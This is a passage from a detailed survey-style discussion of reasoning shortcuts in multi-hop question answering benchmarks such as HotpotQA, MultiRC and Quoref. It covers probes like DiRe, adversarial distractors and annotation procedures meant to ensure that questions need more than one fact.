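Single-paragraph BERT did much worse on comparison questions. Min and colleagues sorted these questions by type of comparison, using a program that looks for words such as "older" or "both".

| Category | Example | Share | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both facts | "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" | 45% | 54.46 |
| Depends on the context | "Are Hot Rod and the Memory of Our People both magazines?" | 36% | 56.16 |
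| Needs one fact | "Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers?" | 17% | 70.54 |

Most comparison questions offer two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50. The model scored barely above that in the first two categories. For the magazine question, one paragraph is enough if it shows that Hot Rod isn't a magazine, because the answer is then "no". If Hot Rod is a magazine, the reader has to check the other title too. For the question about the writers, Roth's paragraph is enough either way, because if he wasn't from England, the answer must be Childers. Yang and colleagues had noticed this weakness in their question about Iron Maiden and AC/DC, but 17% of the comparison questions still had it.

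The program probably undercounts the questions that need both facts. For example, it labels "Are Cardinal Health and Kansas City Southern located in the same state?" as dependent on the context, but a reader can answer that question from one paragraph only if it gives both companies' locations.

Comparison questions are harder to answer by a shortcut because they name both candidates and both are the right type, which makes the wrong one a strong distractor. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, used these categories when they built 2WikiMultiHopQA, a benchmark whose questions come from templates. They discarded comparison templates that would produce questions of the two weaker kinds.

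### Searching all of Wikipedia

In the open-domain setting, a question with weak distractors may need both paragraphs after all, because Wikipedia has many actresses who held a government position. Single-paragraph BERT scored only about 38 there. Much of the drop occurs because the search program doesn't find the paragraph with the answer, which leaves any model with nothing to copy the answer from. The low score alone is therefore not evidence that open-domain questions force a model to combine paragraphs.

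Min and colleagues varied the model's input to separate the effect of missing gold paragraphs from the effect of extra distractors. The model scored 39.12 with 500 paragraphs from a TF-IDF search, and 53.12 when they added the two gold paragraphs. Missing paragraphs therefore account for 14 points of the drop from the original 67.08. The other 14 points were lost because the model had about 500 distractors instead of eight. Some of that loss may come from questions that now need both paragraphs, and some from ordinary mistakes, which become more likely with more paragraphs. The score of 53.12 also means that most of the shortcuts still worked with hundreds of distractors.

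Yang and colleagues' baseline shows the same effect of search. Its F1 on bridge questions fell from 59.09 with distractors to 30.42 in the open-domain setting, but on comparison questions only from 55.05 to 50.70. A comparison question names both articles the search has to find. A bridge question usually names only one, and the search would need the missing name, such as "bonobo", to find the other.

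Better search later removed most of this obstacle. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Answering Complex Open-Domain Questions with Multi-Hop Dense Retrieval*, trained a system that finds one passage, adds it to the question, and searches again with the combined text. The second search can then use the word "bonobo" from the first passage. The top two results were the two gold paragraphs for 65.9% of questions, compared with 10.3% for TF-IDF. When the system also used a stronger reading model, open-domain F1 reached 75.3, higher than single-paragraph BERT had scored with only ten paragraphs to read.

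This search uses one paragraph to find another, as the writers of bridge questions intended. But the component that extracts the answer may still use a shortcut once it has the right passages. An open collection can also contain routes to the answer that the question writer never saw. Xiong and colleagues examined 50 bridge questions for which their system's chosen passages had been counted as wrong, and found that about half of the choices were valid alternatives.

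### Distractors chosen to mislead the model

Weak distractors accounted for about half of the shortcuts in the sample of bridge questions (35 of 69), so the obvious fix is to choose stronger ones. Min and colleagues tried this by retrieving 50 paragraphs for each question with TF-IDF, running single-paragraph BERT on all of them, and keeping the eight wrong paragraphs it scored as most likely to contain the answer. Fewer than 10% of these were among the original distractors. In a second version, they first narrowed the 50 to paragraphs about the same type of thing as the gold paragraphs, such as people.

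| Distractors in the test | Trained with original distractors | Trained with adversarial distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| Adversarial | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| Adversarial, same type | 40.73 | 58.42 |

The new distractors cut the model's F1 from 67.08 to 46.84. Retraining on questions with distractors chosen the same way raised it to 60.10, recovering about two thirds of the loss.

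The retrained model still reads each paragraph separately, so retraining could not have helped this much if the new distractors had made both gold paragraphs necessary. Most of the 20-point drop therefore came from the first model's reliance on particular cues, and other cues in the answer paragraph remained available. The retrained model also scored lower than the first model on the original distractors (59.12), which suggests that it had replaced some cues with others. It may even have learned to avoid the kind of paragraph that the first model tended to pick, a cue that exists only because that model chose the distractors. Some of the seven points it didn't recover might come from questions that now need both paragraphs, but the experiment doesn't separate these from questions that merely became harder.

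TF-IDF also limits this repair, because all 50 candidates come from a search on the question's words. For the bonobo question, they may well be 50 more nature reserves. Min and colleagues left open the problem of choosing a small set of distractors that make both paragraphs necessary, and later work on adversarial passages took it up.

Choosing questions by a model's failures has a similar weakness. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four benchmarks of inference and common sense and removed the examples that were easy for a given model, repeating this with 18 models. Filtering with a stronger model generally made the remaining examples harder for all the models, but it reduced the filtering model's own performance most. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the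 same pretrained model. On the two benchmarks where they could check, human annotators also disagreed more about the remaining examples. They advise against measuring a benchmark's difficulty with the model that helped to build it.

A single-hop model solved about 80% of the 192,606 questions collected for 2WikiMultiHopQA, averaging 86.7 on the full collection. Ho and colleagues put the solved questions into the training set and drew the development and test questions from the rest. After this filtering, a single-hop BERT model scored 55.9 on the benchmark, compared with 64.6 on HotpotQA. They take the lower score as evidence that many of their questions require multi-hop reasoning.

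## How much of a model's score comes from facts it never connected?

Single-paragraph BERT showed how high a model could score on HotpotQA without connecting two paragraphs, but not how much models that could read both paragraphs relied on the same shortcuts.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues made the first general attempt to measure this in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (2020). Their method changes only the text a model receives, so it works on any model and any benchmark where annotators have marked the supporting facts.

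### Two facts that never meet

One example question asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. One supporting fact is that the Cold War started in 1947, and the other is that India became independent in 1947. A careful reader takes the year from the first fact and uses it to find the second.

India is the only country in the context with a date of independence, so a model can answer correctly without knowing when the Cold War started. If the model also has to mark its supporting facts, it can find one by searching for "Cold War" and the other by searching for a country's independence. It can therefore get both the answer and the supporting facts right without using the year the Cold War started.

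Trivedi and colleagues define disconnected reasoning as reaching the answer by handling the supporting facts separately, without using one to select or interpret another. It includes single-paragraph shortcuts and cases where a model finds every supporting fact but never links them. For its reasoning to count as connected, a model only has to use the information in one fact to find or use another, and it may find that first fact in isolation from the others. The method doesn't test whether the model combines the facts sensibly.

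### Running the model twice

To detect disconnected reasoning, Trivedi and colleagues run the model once without the Cold War fact and once without the India fact, leaving the rest of the context in place. Each run gives an answer and a confidence score, and they keep the answer with the higher score. Neither run had both facts, so if that answer is right, the model didn't need to connect them.

More generally, let $C$ be the context, and split the supporting facts into two groups, $F_1$ and $F_2$, neither of them empty. The model gives the answer $a_1$ with confidence $s(a_1)$ when it reads $C$ without $F_2$, and $a_2$ with confidence $s(a_2)$ when it reads $C$ without $F_1$. The DiRe condition (short for "disconnected reasoning") holds if there is a split for which the more confident answer is the correct answer $A$:

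$$A = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1, a_2\}} s(a)$$

Suppose the model answers "India" with a confidence of 0.9 when the Cold War fact is missing, and "Germany" with a confidence of 0.2 when the India fact is missing. "India" has the higher confidence, so the condition holds. If the context also mentioned that Ghana became independent in 1957, the model would have to choose between India and Ghana without the Cold War date, and the condition would hold only if it happened to choose India.

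The confidence scores matter because the model gets no indication of which run contains the answer. A model that gives very high confidence scores when the answer is missing can fail this test even if it always takes its answers from a single fact.

For the task of marking supporting facts, Trivedi and colleagues pool the facts the model marks in the two runs. The condition holds if the pooled set is exactly right.

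### Why three facts need three splits

Two facts can be split in only one way, but $n$ facts can be split in $2^{n-1} - 1$ ways. Each fact can go into either group, which gives $2^n$ arrangements. Two of these leave a group empty. The others come in pairs that differ only in which group is called $F_1$, so the number of different splits is

$$\frac{2^n - 2}{2} = 2^{n-1} - 1$$

For three facts this gives $(8 - 2)/2 = 3$ splits, or six runs of the model. Four facts have seven splits.

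A longer version of the lighthouse question, "In which county did the designer of the Harrow Lighthouse grow up?", shows why one split isn't enough. There are three supporting facts: Brandt designed the lighthouse (A), she grew up in Tolm (B), and Tolm is in the county of Marrick (C). Suppose the passage gives the counties of several towns but mentions only one place where anybody grew up. A model can then pick Tolm because it is the only childhood home and look up its county, connecting B with C without using A.

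| Split | What the model can do | Condition holds? |
|---|---|---|
| A from B and C | Without A, it still gets from Tolm to Marrick | Yes |
| B from A and C | Without B, it can't choose among the counties; without A and C, Tolm's county is missing | No |
| C from A and B | Without C, Tolm's county is missing; without A and B, it can't choose among the counties | No |

Only the split that isolates A exposes this model, so Trivedi and colleagues try every split and use the model's best result. But questions with more facts have more splits, which give the model more chances for a lucky guess, so results for questions with different numbers of facts are not strictly comparable.

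### A score for the model and a score for the benchmark

For each question $q$ in a benchmark $D$, let $S_q$ be the F1 of a model $M$ with the full context, and $P_q$ its F1 on the probe, meaning the F1 of the answer chosen from the cut contexts. The model's DiRe score is the average of whichever is lower:

$$\text{DiRe}(M, D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{q \in D} \min(S_q, P_q)$$

Trivedi and colleagues count the lower of a model's full-context and probe scores on a question as disconnected, so the disconnected part never exceeds the full-context score. If the model scores 100 with the full context and 40 on the probe, 40 points count as disconnected, and the researchers credit the other 60 to combining facts. If it scores 40 with the full context and 100 on the probe, all 40 points count as disconnected.

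The benchmark's own score estimates how well a model could do if it specialized in disconnected reasoning. For this, they train the strongest available model, $M^*$, on the cut contexts and average its probe results:

$$\text{DiRe}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{q \in D} P_q(M^*)$$

The builders of MuSiQue, a later multi-hop benchmark, used this score to compare it with HotpotQA.

### XLNet's 17.5 points

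Trivedi and colleagues tested two models on HotpotQA. One was XLNet, a language model from 2019 that could process all ten paragraphs at once. The other was their own version of Yang and colleagues' baseline, a much simpler recurrent network that processes text word by word. They treated the two gold paragraphs as the supporting facts because they found the labels on individual sentences too noisy.

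XLNet's answer F1 was 71.9, and the recurrent network's was 60.2. By the probe's estimate, only 17.5 of XLNet's points came from combining facts, about the same as for the recurrent network. Nearly all of XLNet's lead therefore came from better disconnected reasoning. When the models also had to name the supporting paragraphs, XLNet led by 14 points on the joint score, but only 3 of those points came from combining facts.

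Asking for supporting facts didn't make this benchmark much harder to cheat. After training on the cut contexts, XLNet reached an F1 of 91.2 for finding the supporting paragraphs and 75.7 for the supporting sentences, without ever seeing both gold paragraphs together.

XLNet was trained on complete contexts, so it might have failed some probe questions only because the cut contexts were unfamiliar. Trivedi and colleagues checked this by training the models further on 1% or 5% of the probe data. The results hardly changed, and their estimates average over the versions with and without this training.

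As a sanity check, they built a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and so can't connect anything. Its F1 was 67.4 with the full context and, as expected, nearly the same on the probe. But this result is almost automatic, because each paragraph is missing from at most one of the two cut contexts. The paragraph this model scores highest is therefore always present in at least one of them, and its answer is chosen again. The check confirms that the probe can detect a model that never connects facts, but not that the ordinary XLNet's 17.5 points come from connecting them.

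The ordinary XLNet scored 59.8 for answers when trained on the cut contexts. Trivedi and colleagues describe such scores as an upper estimate of what disconnected reasoning can achieve, but their own single-paragraph model scored 67.4. Disconnected reasoning can therefore probably score higher on HotpotQA than the 59.8 suggests.

### Could have, or did?

XLNet could also earn the remaining 54.4 points of its score without being given both facts together. This doesn't mean it ignored one of the facts when it was given both.

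People would also score poorly on this measure. The students tested by Min and colleagues lost only about five points without the paragraph that identifies the bridge, so only those five points would count as coming from combined facts, compared with 17.5 for XLNet. The comparison is rough because nobody also tested the students without the paragraph that contains the answer. Graduate students can surely connect two paragraphs, but when one was missing, they made a sensible guess from the rest. XLNet may have done the same.

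The probe shows that XLNet can get most of its score without combining facts, so that part of the score isn't evidence that it can combine them. This doesn't fully establish that the model answers without combining facts when it has all of them. But for anyone who wants to use HotpotQA to measure that ability, the result is nearly as damaging as proof that the model doesn't combine them.

### Later runs of the probe

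Guo, Gong and Lai repeated the test with four models in *Counterfactual Multihop QA* (2022) and tried to train the shortcuts away. During training, they summed three predictions for each paragraph: one from the full context, one from the paragraph surrounded by unrelated text, and one from the full context with some of the paragraph's words scrambled. The last two are meant to account for whatever a model can learn without connecting the paragraphs, leaving the connections to the full-context prediction, which is the only one they used in testing.

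| Model | Full context, usual training | Probe, usual training | Full context, new training | Probe, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.2 | 47.5 | 74.0 | 45.5 |
| XLNet | 76.2 | 50.3 | 75.9 | 49.8 |
| DFGN | 71.7 | 44.5 | 73.3 | 48.3 |
| HGN | 73.3 | 47.0 | 70.9 | 41.1 |

(All figures are answer F1. DFGN and HGN are systems that link the names and sentences in the paragraphs into a network.)

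With the usual training, each model's probe score was about 26 or 27 points below its full score, a larger gap than the 17.5 points Trivedi and colleagues found for XLNet. Guo and colleagues first narrowed each context to its most relevant paragraphs, which may explain part of the difference. The measured amount of multi-hop reasoning depends a good deal on the setup, so I wouldn't read much into a gap of a few points between two models from different papers.

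The new training had little effect on answers. The probe score fell by half a point for XLNet, two points for BERT and almost six for HGN, though HGN also lost 2.4 points with the full context. It rose by nearly four points for DFGN. The clearest improvement was in marking supporting paragraphs. On the probe, BERT marked exactly the right paragraphs for 17.3% of questions before the new training and 3.7% after it.

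All of these models had trained on HotpotQA, so they could have picked up its quirks there. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested Llama-2-13B, a language model that had no such training and saw only a few examples in its prompt. It scored 68.7 on 4,174 original questions and 44.2 on 5,000 probe examples in which the bridging paragraph was missing. The two sets differ in size, so the gap between the scores is only a rough measure of how much the missing paragraph mattered. In another of their tests on HotpotQA, the same model scored only 50.8 with the full context. Still, the score of 44.2 suggests that a model can find many of these shortcuts without training on the benchmark.

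### Noticing that a fact is missing

A model that never used the date of the Cold War still answers "India" after that fact is deleted. If it has to name a second supporting fact, it picks the next best match, such as a sentence about a war that started in 1950. A model that connects the facts should detect that 1950 doesn't match 1947.

Trivedi and colleagues turned this into a harder test called contrastive support sufficiency. The model receives three versions of each context and must classify each by whether it contains enough information to answer the question.

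| Version of the context | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Without the Cold War fact | Not sufficient |
| Without the India fact | Not sufficient |
| Without one unneeded fact | Sufficient; the answer is "India" |

The sufficient version leaves out the unneeded fact so that all three versions contain the same number of facts. Otherwise the model could identify the sufficient version by its length. If the model misjudges whether any version is sufficient, it scores zero for the whole question. If all three judgments are right, its score is its ordinary F1 on the sufficient version. A model that always says "sufficient" therefore scores zero, and one that flips a coin gets all three judgments right one time in eight. A question with $n$ supporting facts has $2^n - 1$ versions, so a question with three facts has seven.

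A model could also pass this test without connecting the facts, by checking for each one separately and calling the context sufficient if it finds both. Trivedi and colleagues measured how well this works by training XLNet on contexts that lacked one or both facts. The model had to identify whether the context contained one of the needed facts or neither, and give the answer when it could. It scored 40.7, compared with 59.8 for disconnected reasoning on the original HotpotQA.

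That is a clear improvement, but 40.7 is still high for a test meant to require both facts. The single-paragraph XLNet even scored 44.1 on the new test, down from 67.4. It labelled each paragraph separately as supporting or not, and predicted that the context was sufficient if more than one got the supporting label. This works because every HotpotQA question has exactly two gold paragraphs.

Adding misleading passages, as Jiang and Bansal did in 2019, limited disconnected reasoning less than the sufficiency test did. On a joint score for answers and supporting sentences, XLNet could reach 47 by disconnected reasoning with the misleading passages, 36 with the sufficiency test and 33 with both.

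### Is the new test harder for the right reason?

Scores could also fall simply because a model has to get three things right instead of one. To rule this out, Trivedi and colleagues made three copies of each question, removed a random unneeded paragraph from each, and required correct answers on all three. XLNet's scores barely changed. This shows that grouping alone barely lowers scores, although answering the same question three times is easier than making three different judgments.

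A context may also still be sufficient after a gold paragraph is removed. One HotpotQA question asks which genre of music both Dusty Drake and Joe Diffie sing. Both the gold paragraph on Diffie and a distractor about one of his songs call him a country singer. If that gold paragraph is removed, a model that labels the context sufficient is right, but the test marks it wrong.

Crowdworkers checked one distractor for each of 115 questions and found that two (1.7%) could replace a gold paragraph. Trivedi and colleagues calculated that at this rate people would lose about 6 points of exact match on the new test, while XLNet lost about 18. They conclude that mislabelled contexts can't explain XLNet's drop.

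The sample is too small to settle this. With only two cases among 115, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, and at that rate the same calculation gives a loss of about 18 points for people too. Giving people the new test would have been more convincing.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, thought that judging whether two paragraphs are sufficient was relatively easy, since XLNet had reached an F1 of 96.7 on it, so they applied the idea to single sentences. Their example is a question about which country became independent when World War II ended, with a passage that says only that Korea became independent in 1945. They trained a model to be less confident when it sees an answer sentence like this without the rest of the evidence. Penalizing confidence on incomplete passages also made the model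 less confident on complete ones, so they trained a second part of the model to answer from incomplete evidence on purpose, and pushed the main part's predictions away from the second part's.

Much larger models have had trouble recognizing when they lack information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading language models on questions that nobody could answer as asked, for example because a detail was missing. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at declining to answer, and extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average.

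### What else changes when text disappears

Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may treat a shortened context differently from a full one. They raise this about the sufficiency test, where it means that even a high score only suggests that a model combines facts. The same doubt applies to the probe. A model that connects the facts when it has them may guess when it doesn't, which makes its reasoning look more disconnected than it is. A model may also answer wrongly because text is missing, even if it never used that text, which has the opposite effect. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), a study of language puzzles, reports such errors by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash after deletions that should have been harmless.

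A simple precaution is to delete a similar amount of unneeded text and check whether accuracy changes. Tao and colleagues did this in 2026 alongside their Behavioral Necessity Rate, which measures how often a model fails when one needed piece of evidence is removed. On HotpotQA, current models answered 81.5% of questions correctly with some of the unneeded text removed and 81.2% with the full text, so missing text alone does not seem to lower their accuracy on this benchmark.

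Prior knowledge is a harder problem. A model that has already learned when the Cold War started can use the date to pick out India even if the text doesn't mention it. The model has then connected two facts, as the question requires, but the probe counts its answer as disconnected because only one of the facts was in the context. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair to the model. They expect the sufficiency test to help, because a model that connects facts should be better at detecting that one is missing. But a model that has already learned the date can answer without finding it in the text, so it may not detect the omission.

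Finally, the method treats the context as an unordered set of facts. That suits HotpotQA, where each paragraph is the opening of a separate article and makes sense alone. Sentences in a continuous passage depend on each other. If we delete "The Harrow Lighthouse stands on the northern tip of Skell Island" from the lighthouse passage, the next sentence says that Ada Brandt designed "it", and the reader can't tell what "it" is. If we delete that next sentence instead, the passage mentions "Brandt" without having said who that is. A model could learn to tell from such unexplained references alone that a sentence is missing. For passages like those in MultiRC, Trivedi and colleagues therefore suggest carefully replacing facts instead of dropping them.

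## Can annotation in steps keep out questions that one sentence answers?

Researchers discovered the shortcuts in HotpotQA and WikiHop only after both benchmarks were in use. Annotation in steps is meant to catch such shortcuts earlier. Writing and checking questions become separate tasks, and every question has to pass a test between them. The clearest example is MultiRC, a multiple-choice benchmark from 2018, because its test directly checks whether a single sentence can answer the question.

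### The four steps of MultiRC

Khashabi and colleagues began with 871 paragraphs of 6 to 18 sentences from seven kinds of source, including news, fiction and school science books. In the first step, five crowdworkers read each paragraph and each wrote three to five questions about it. The researchers told them to write questions that could be answered from the paragraph but not from any single sentence in it. For each question, the crowdworkers also gave a correct answer and listed the sentences needed to reach it. The researchers discarded questions that needed fewer than two sentences or more than four.

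In the second step, the researchers tested each question by pairing it with each of its listed sentences. They showed every pair to at least three other people, who said whether they could answer the question from that sentence alone. No checker saw two pairs from the same paragraph, so nobody could combine sentences from memory. If a majority said yes to any one sentence, the researchers rejected the question.

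One question that passed, about the plot of a film, is "Who is stalking Mary?" A checker who sees only "He stalks Mary many ways" can't tell who "he" is. Other sentences say that Mary hit an injured man with a golf club, that a man called Timothy Emser is missing, and that Emser survived.

The majority rule is lenient. Suppose a question has two listed sentences, and three people check whether each sentence alone answers it. If one of the three says yes for each sentence, the question stays in, although two of the six checkers thought one sentence was enough. Those two may have relied on background knowledge, but they may also have noticed a shortcut that the other four missed.

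In the third step, three workers wrote as many correct and incorrect answers to each question as they could think of. The incorrect ones had to be plausible, such as the names of other people in the paragraph. In the fourth step, three workers checked the questions and answers for errors and selected all the answers they thought were correct. The researchers reviewed the cases where these selections differed from the labels from the third step.

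MultiRC is therefore not an extractive benchmark. A system judges each answer option as true or false, without being told how many are true. About 35% of the correct options appear word for word in the paragraph. Others combine pieces of it. For example, "They learn to follow rules and work together" joins phrases from two sentences. The single-sentence check takes place before anyone writes the options, so the builders of a span-based benchmark could use it too.

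### Instructions alone did not work

Khashabi and colleagues developed the procedure through two pilot studies. In the first, which used ten film plots, many workers were not native speakers of English and wrote ungrammatical questions, so the researchers restricted the writing task to workers in countries where English is the main language. They also did the checking tasks themselves and compared their judgments with the workers'. The two groups agreed 98% of the time on whether an answer option was correct, but much less often on whether one sentence could answer a question.

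To fix this, the researchers told workers not to use background knowledge and gave examples of questions that broke the rule. They also encouraged checkers to write down the answer whenever they judged a sentence sufficient. They report that this improved the judgments considerably, possibly because people who have to produce an answer notice when they only thought they knew it. They give no figures, and they changed the instructions at the same time, so it's unclear how much writing down the answers contributed. A second pilot with 50 paragraphs led to only minor changes.

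Even with the revised instructions, the question writers kept producing questions that one sentence could answer. They wrote 9,872 questions, of which 5,825 (59%) ended up in the benchmark. About 3,700, more than a third, failed the single-sentence check, although the writers had clear instructions and examples and had to list the required sentences themselves. The remaining 350 or so are unaccounted for in the paper. Khashabi and colleagues attribute the failures to honest mistakes.

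The size of MultiRC varies from source to source. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, list it as 9,872, which includes the rejected questions. The paper itself also exists in two versions. The one in the conference proceedings, which is the source of the figures above, has 871 paragraphs and a human F1 of 86.4 on part of the development set. The abstract that Khashabi and colleagues published online mentions more than 6,500 questions, more than 1,000 paragraphs and a human F1 of 88.1. (F1 here measures whether people selected the right options, not word overlap.)

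### The MCTest audit

Khashabi and colleagues also ran their check on about 60 MCTest questions that the question writers had labelled as needing several sentences. MCTest doesn't record which sentences those are, so they paired each question with every sentence of its story. About half of the questions were answerable from one sentence. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 63%, but even 37% would make the writers' labels a poor guide to whether a question needs several sentences.

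Pairing a question with every sentence gives the checkers more chances to say yes by mistake. Suppose each checker wrongly says yes to 5% of sentences, independently of the others. The probability that at least two out of three do so is

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.007$$

The risk of a wrongful rejection is then about 1.4% for a question with two listed sentences and about 14% for a question paired with all 20 sentences of a story. Mistakes at this rate would be far too few to account for half the questions.

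The audit also covered sentences that the check on MultiRC skips. If the researchers had paired each MultiRC question with every sentence of its paragraph, they might have had to reject more questions.

### What a checker with one sentence can't notice

The check on MultiRC covers only the sentences that the question's writer listed. For "Where did the designer of the Harrow Lighthouse grow up?", a writer would probably list the sentence about Brandt designing the lighthouse and the one about her growing up in Tolm. Suppose the passage also said, "A plaque in Tolm marks the childhood home of the lighthouse's designer." That sentence would answer the question by itself, but checkers wouldn't see it if the writer had overlooked it.

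A more serious problem is that a person who sees only one sentence can't compare it with the others. Someone shown "Brandt grew up in the fishing port of Tolm" should say that it doesn't answer the question, because they can't tell from it who designed the lighthouse. The question then passes, even though a model with the whole passage could answer it by the same answer-type matching that worked on many HotpotQA questions. To detect this, a checker would need the passage with one listed sentence removed, much as Min and colleagues gave students nine of the ten HotpotQA paragraphs.

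Questions that one sentence answers can also get through because the checkers judged each question before it had any answer options, whereas a model gets the options too. One MultiRC question asks what human children learn by playing games and sports. A sentence in the paragraph says that games and sports "can help them learn to follow rules", and the next sentence adds that they learn to work together. A checker might reasonably say that neither sentence gives the complete answer. But a model given the option "They learn to follow rules and work together" can mark it correct because half of it matches the first of those sentences.

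### Later tests of MultiRC

In their 2019 tests, Sugawara and colleagues trained BERT on complete MultiRC paragraphs and then tested it with parts of the input removed. In one test they kept only the sentences that shared the most words with the question. They did the same with MCTest.

| Text the model received | MultiRC accuracy | MCTest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole passage | 78.0% | 87.8% |
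| Only the sentences most similar to the question | 67.9% | 50.3% |
| No passage | 61.7% | 32.5% |
| (Random guessing) | 50% | 25% |

The raw drop is much smaller for MultiRC, partly because the model scores higher on it without any text. The whole passage adds 16.3 points to MultiRC accuracy, and the most similar sentences alone add 6.2, or 38% of that gain. For MCTest the share is 32%. By this rough measure, one or a few sentences were about as useful in MultiRC, which had the single-sentence check, as in MCTest, which did not, even though MCTest includes many questions meant to need only one sentence. The measure is rough because the sentence with the most shared words is often not the most useful one.

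Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, let the model choose the sentence itself. Their model joins the question to one answer option and runs BERT on the result with each sentence of the paragraph in turn, and once with no sentence at all. Each run $i$ gives a verdict of true or false and a confidence $c_i$, and the model adopts the most confident verdict. It learns which sentences deserve confidence without any labels for them, because training minimizes the weighted sum of the errors $l_i$ from all the runs:

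$$\sum_i w_i\, l_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/\tau}}$$

To keep this sum low, the model has to be confident where its error is small. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favor the most confident run.

This model cannot combine two sentences. Its F1, averaged over true and false options, was 65.2, while an ordinary BERT given the whole paragraph scored 67.3. When Glockner and colleagues also trained the single-sentence model on the annotators' supporting sentences, it reached 67.4. These averages vary by up to 3.5 points between training runs, so the scores do not clearly differ.

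An equal score might mean that most questions don't need several sentences, or that BERT was bad at using them. To find out more, Glockner and colleagues trained the single-sentence model three times with different random starting values. They then sorted the test items, each consisting of one question and one answer option, by how many of the three versions got them right.

| Single-sentence models that were right | Items | F1 of ordinary BERT on these items |
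|---|---|---|
| All three | 2,314 | 93.3 |
| Two | 1,114 | 65.7 |
| One | 779 | 43.9 |
| None | 641 | 11.8 |

All three models were right on 48% of the items. Some of that is luck, since three models guessing by independent coin flips would all be right on about 600 items. The ordinary BERT did very well on the items that the single-sentence models solved and badly on the ones they didn't, which suggests it mostly relied on single sentences too. But all of these models are versions of BERT, so they probably share other weaknesses, and any mislabelled items would lower all of their scores.

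The answer options explain part of this result. When Glockner and colleagues removed all supporting sentences from the paragraphs, the ordinary BERT still rejected 82% of the false options but accepted only 28% of the true ones. A model can usually reject a false option simply because nothing in the text seems to support it. The human checkers did not test for this because they had no options to reject. The single-sentence models tended to accept an option if a sentence contained many of its words. A much simpler program that picked one sentence by word overlap and judged the option from two overlap counts reached an F1 of 58.1.

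These tests show that the human check did not keep single-sentence shortcuts out of MultiRC, but they don't show how well it would work for span answers. A span-based model is given no answer options, so it can't reject false ones or match true ones with the text. It could still find the answer by its type when only one phrase in the passage fits, and the check misses that shortcut too.

In *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*, Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues (2020) judged 14 of 50 sampled answers (28%) to be debatable. Sometimes it was unclear whether each correct option had to be a complete answer or only part of one. They suggest that these debatable answers may explain why people scored only about 84. The fourth step therefore let through many doubtful labels. Mavi and colleagues report that more than 60% of the development questions have at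 least two relevant sentences next to each other. Such a question may still need both sentences, but a model doesn't have to search far for the second one.

### Two passages instead of one

Wadhwa, Embar and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Inference-Oriented Reading Comprehension*, tried to make span questions harder by pairing news articles with Wikipedia passages on a related subject. They asked 15 people to write questions that required both texts. The two sources use different wording, so a question is less likely to resemble the sentence that contains its answer. In their pilot set of 51 questions, called ParallelQA, the sentence most similar to the question contained the answer only about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% in SQuAD.

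One question from Wadhwa and colleagues asks which of two Malawian parties, the MCP or the UDF, won an election. The Wikipedia passage says that President Banda led the MCP and lost. The news article, written before the vote, says that Bakili Muluzi of the UDF was the favorite. A reader is meant to combine the two, but someone with only the news article could name the favorite and be right. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions don't need both passages.

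Three models trained on SQuAD scored between 42.5 and 50.4 F1 on these questions, about 30 points lower than on SQuAD. The drop doesn't show how many of the questions need both passages, because it could also come from the format: the models had never trained on two joined passages in different styles. The researchers did not report testing whether people could answer the questions with one passage missing, which would have been easy with only 51 questions.

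### Writing questions against a live model

Dasigi, Liu and colleagues (2019) collected more than 24,000 span questions for *Quoref* about coreference, which is when different expressions, such as "Brandt" and "she", refer to the same thing. They asked workers to find at least two such expressions in a Wikipedia paragraph and write a question that a reader could answer only by knowing that the expressions refer to the same thing. A BERT model trained on SQuAD tried to answer each question as the worker typed, and the worker could submit the question only if the model's answer was wrong. Dasigi and colleagues limited the work to 21 people who had passed a qualification.

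Unlike MultiRC's checkers, the live model has the whole paragraph, so it can in principle find an answer by looking for the only candidate of the right type. Writers also get immediate feedback from it. But it blocks only the shortcuts that this particular model uses. In a sample of 100 questions, Dasigi and colleagues judged that 78 required resolving a coreference. One of the other 22 is about which city was bombed. The relevant sentence has only "the city", but Bristol is the only city named in the paragraph. The question is in the benchmark, so the live model must have got it wrong.

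The live model would score zero on Quoref by design, but the same kind of model scored 66.4 F1 after training on Quoref, compared with 93.4 for people. It may have learned to resolve coreference, or it may have picked up shortcuts that it had not learned from SQuAD. Dasigi and colleagues found signs of shortcuts. When this model was right, the answer was the first or the most frequently mentioned name in the paragraph 51% of the time, compared with 12% when it was wrong.

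Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension*, tested Quoref for single-sentence shortcuts. They trained a model on only the sentence most similar to each question and left out questions where that sentence lacked the answer, so the model never had to connect sentences in training. It then answered 50.7% of the development questions correctly. A similar model answered only 9.9% correctly on questions generated automatically from ordinary coreference data.

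The 50.7% is not exactly the share of questions that one sentence answers, because Wu and colleagues tested the model on complete paragraphs, where it could have used other sentences with skills it had before this training. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that 78% of the questions need coreference, unless many of the expressions to be connected are in the same sentence, which the instructions for Quoref did not rule out.

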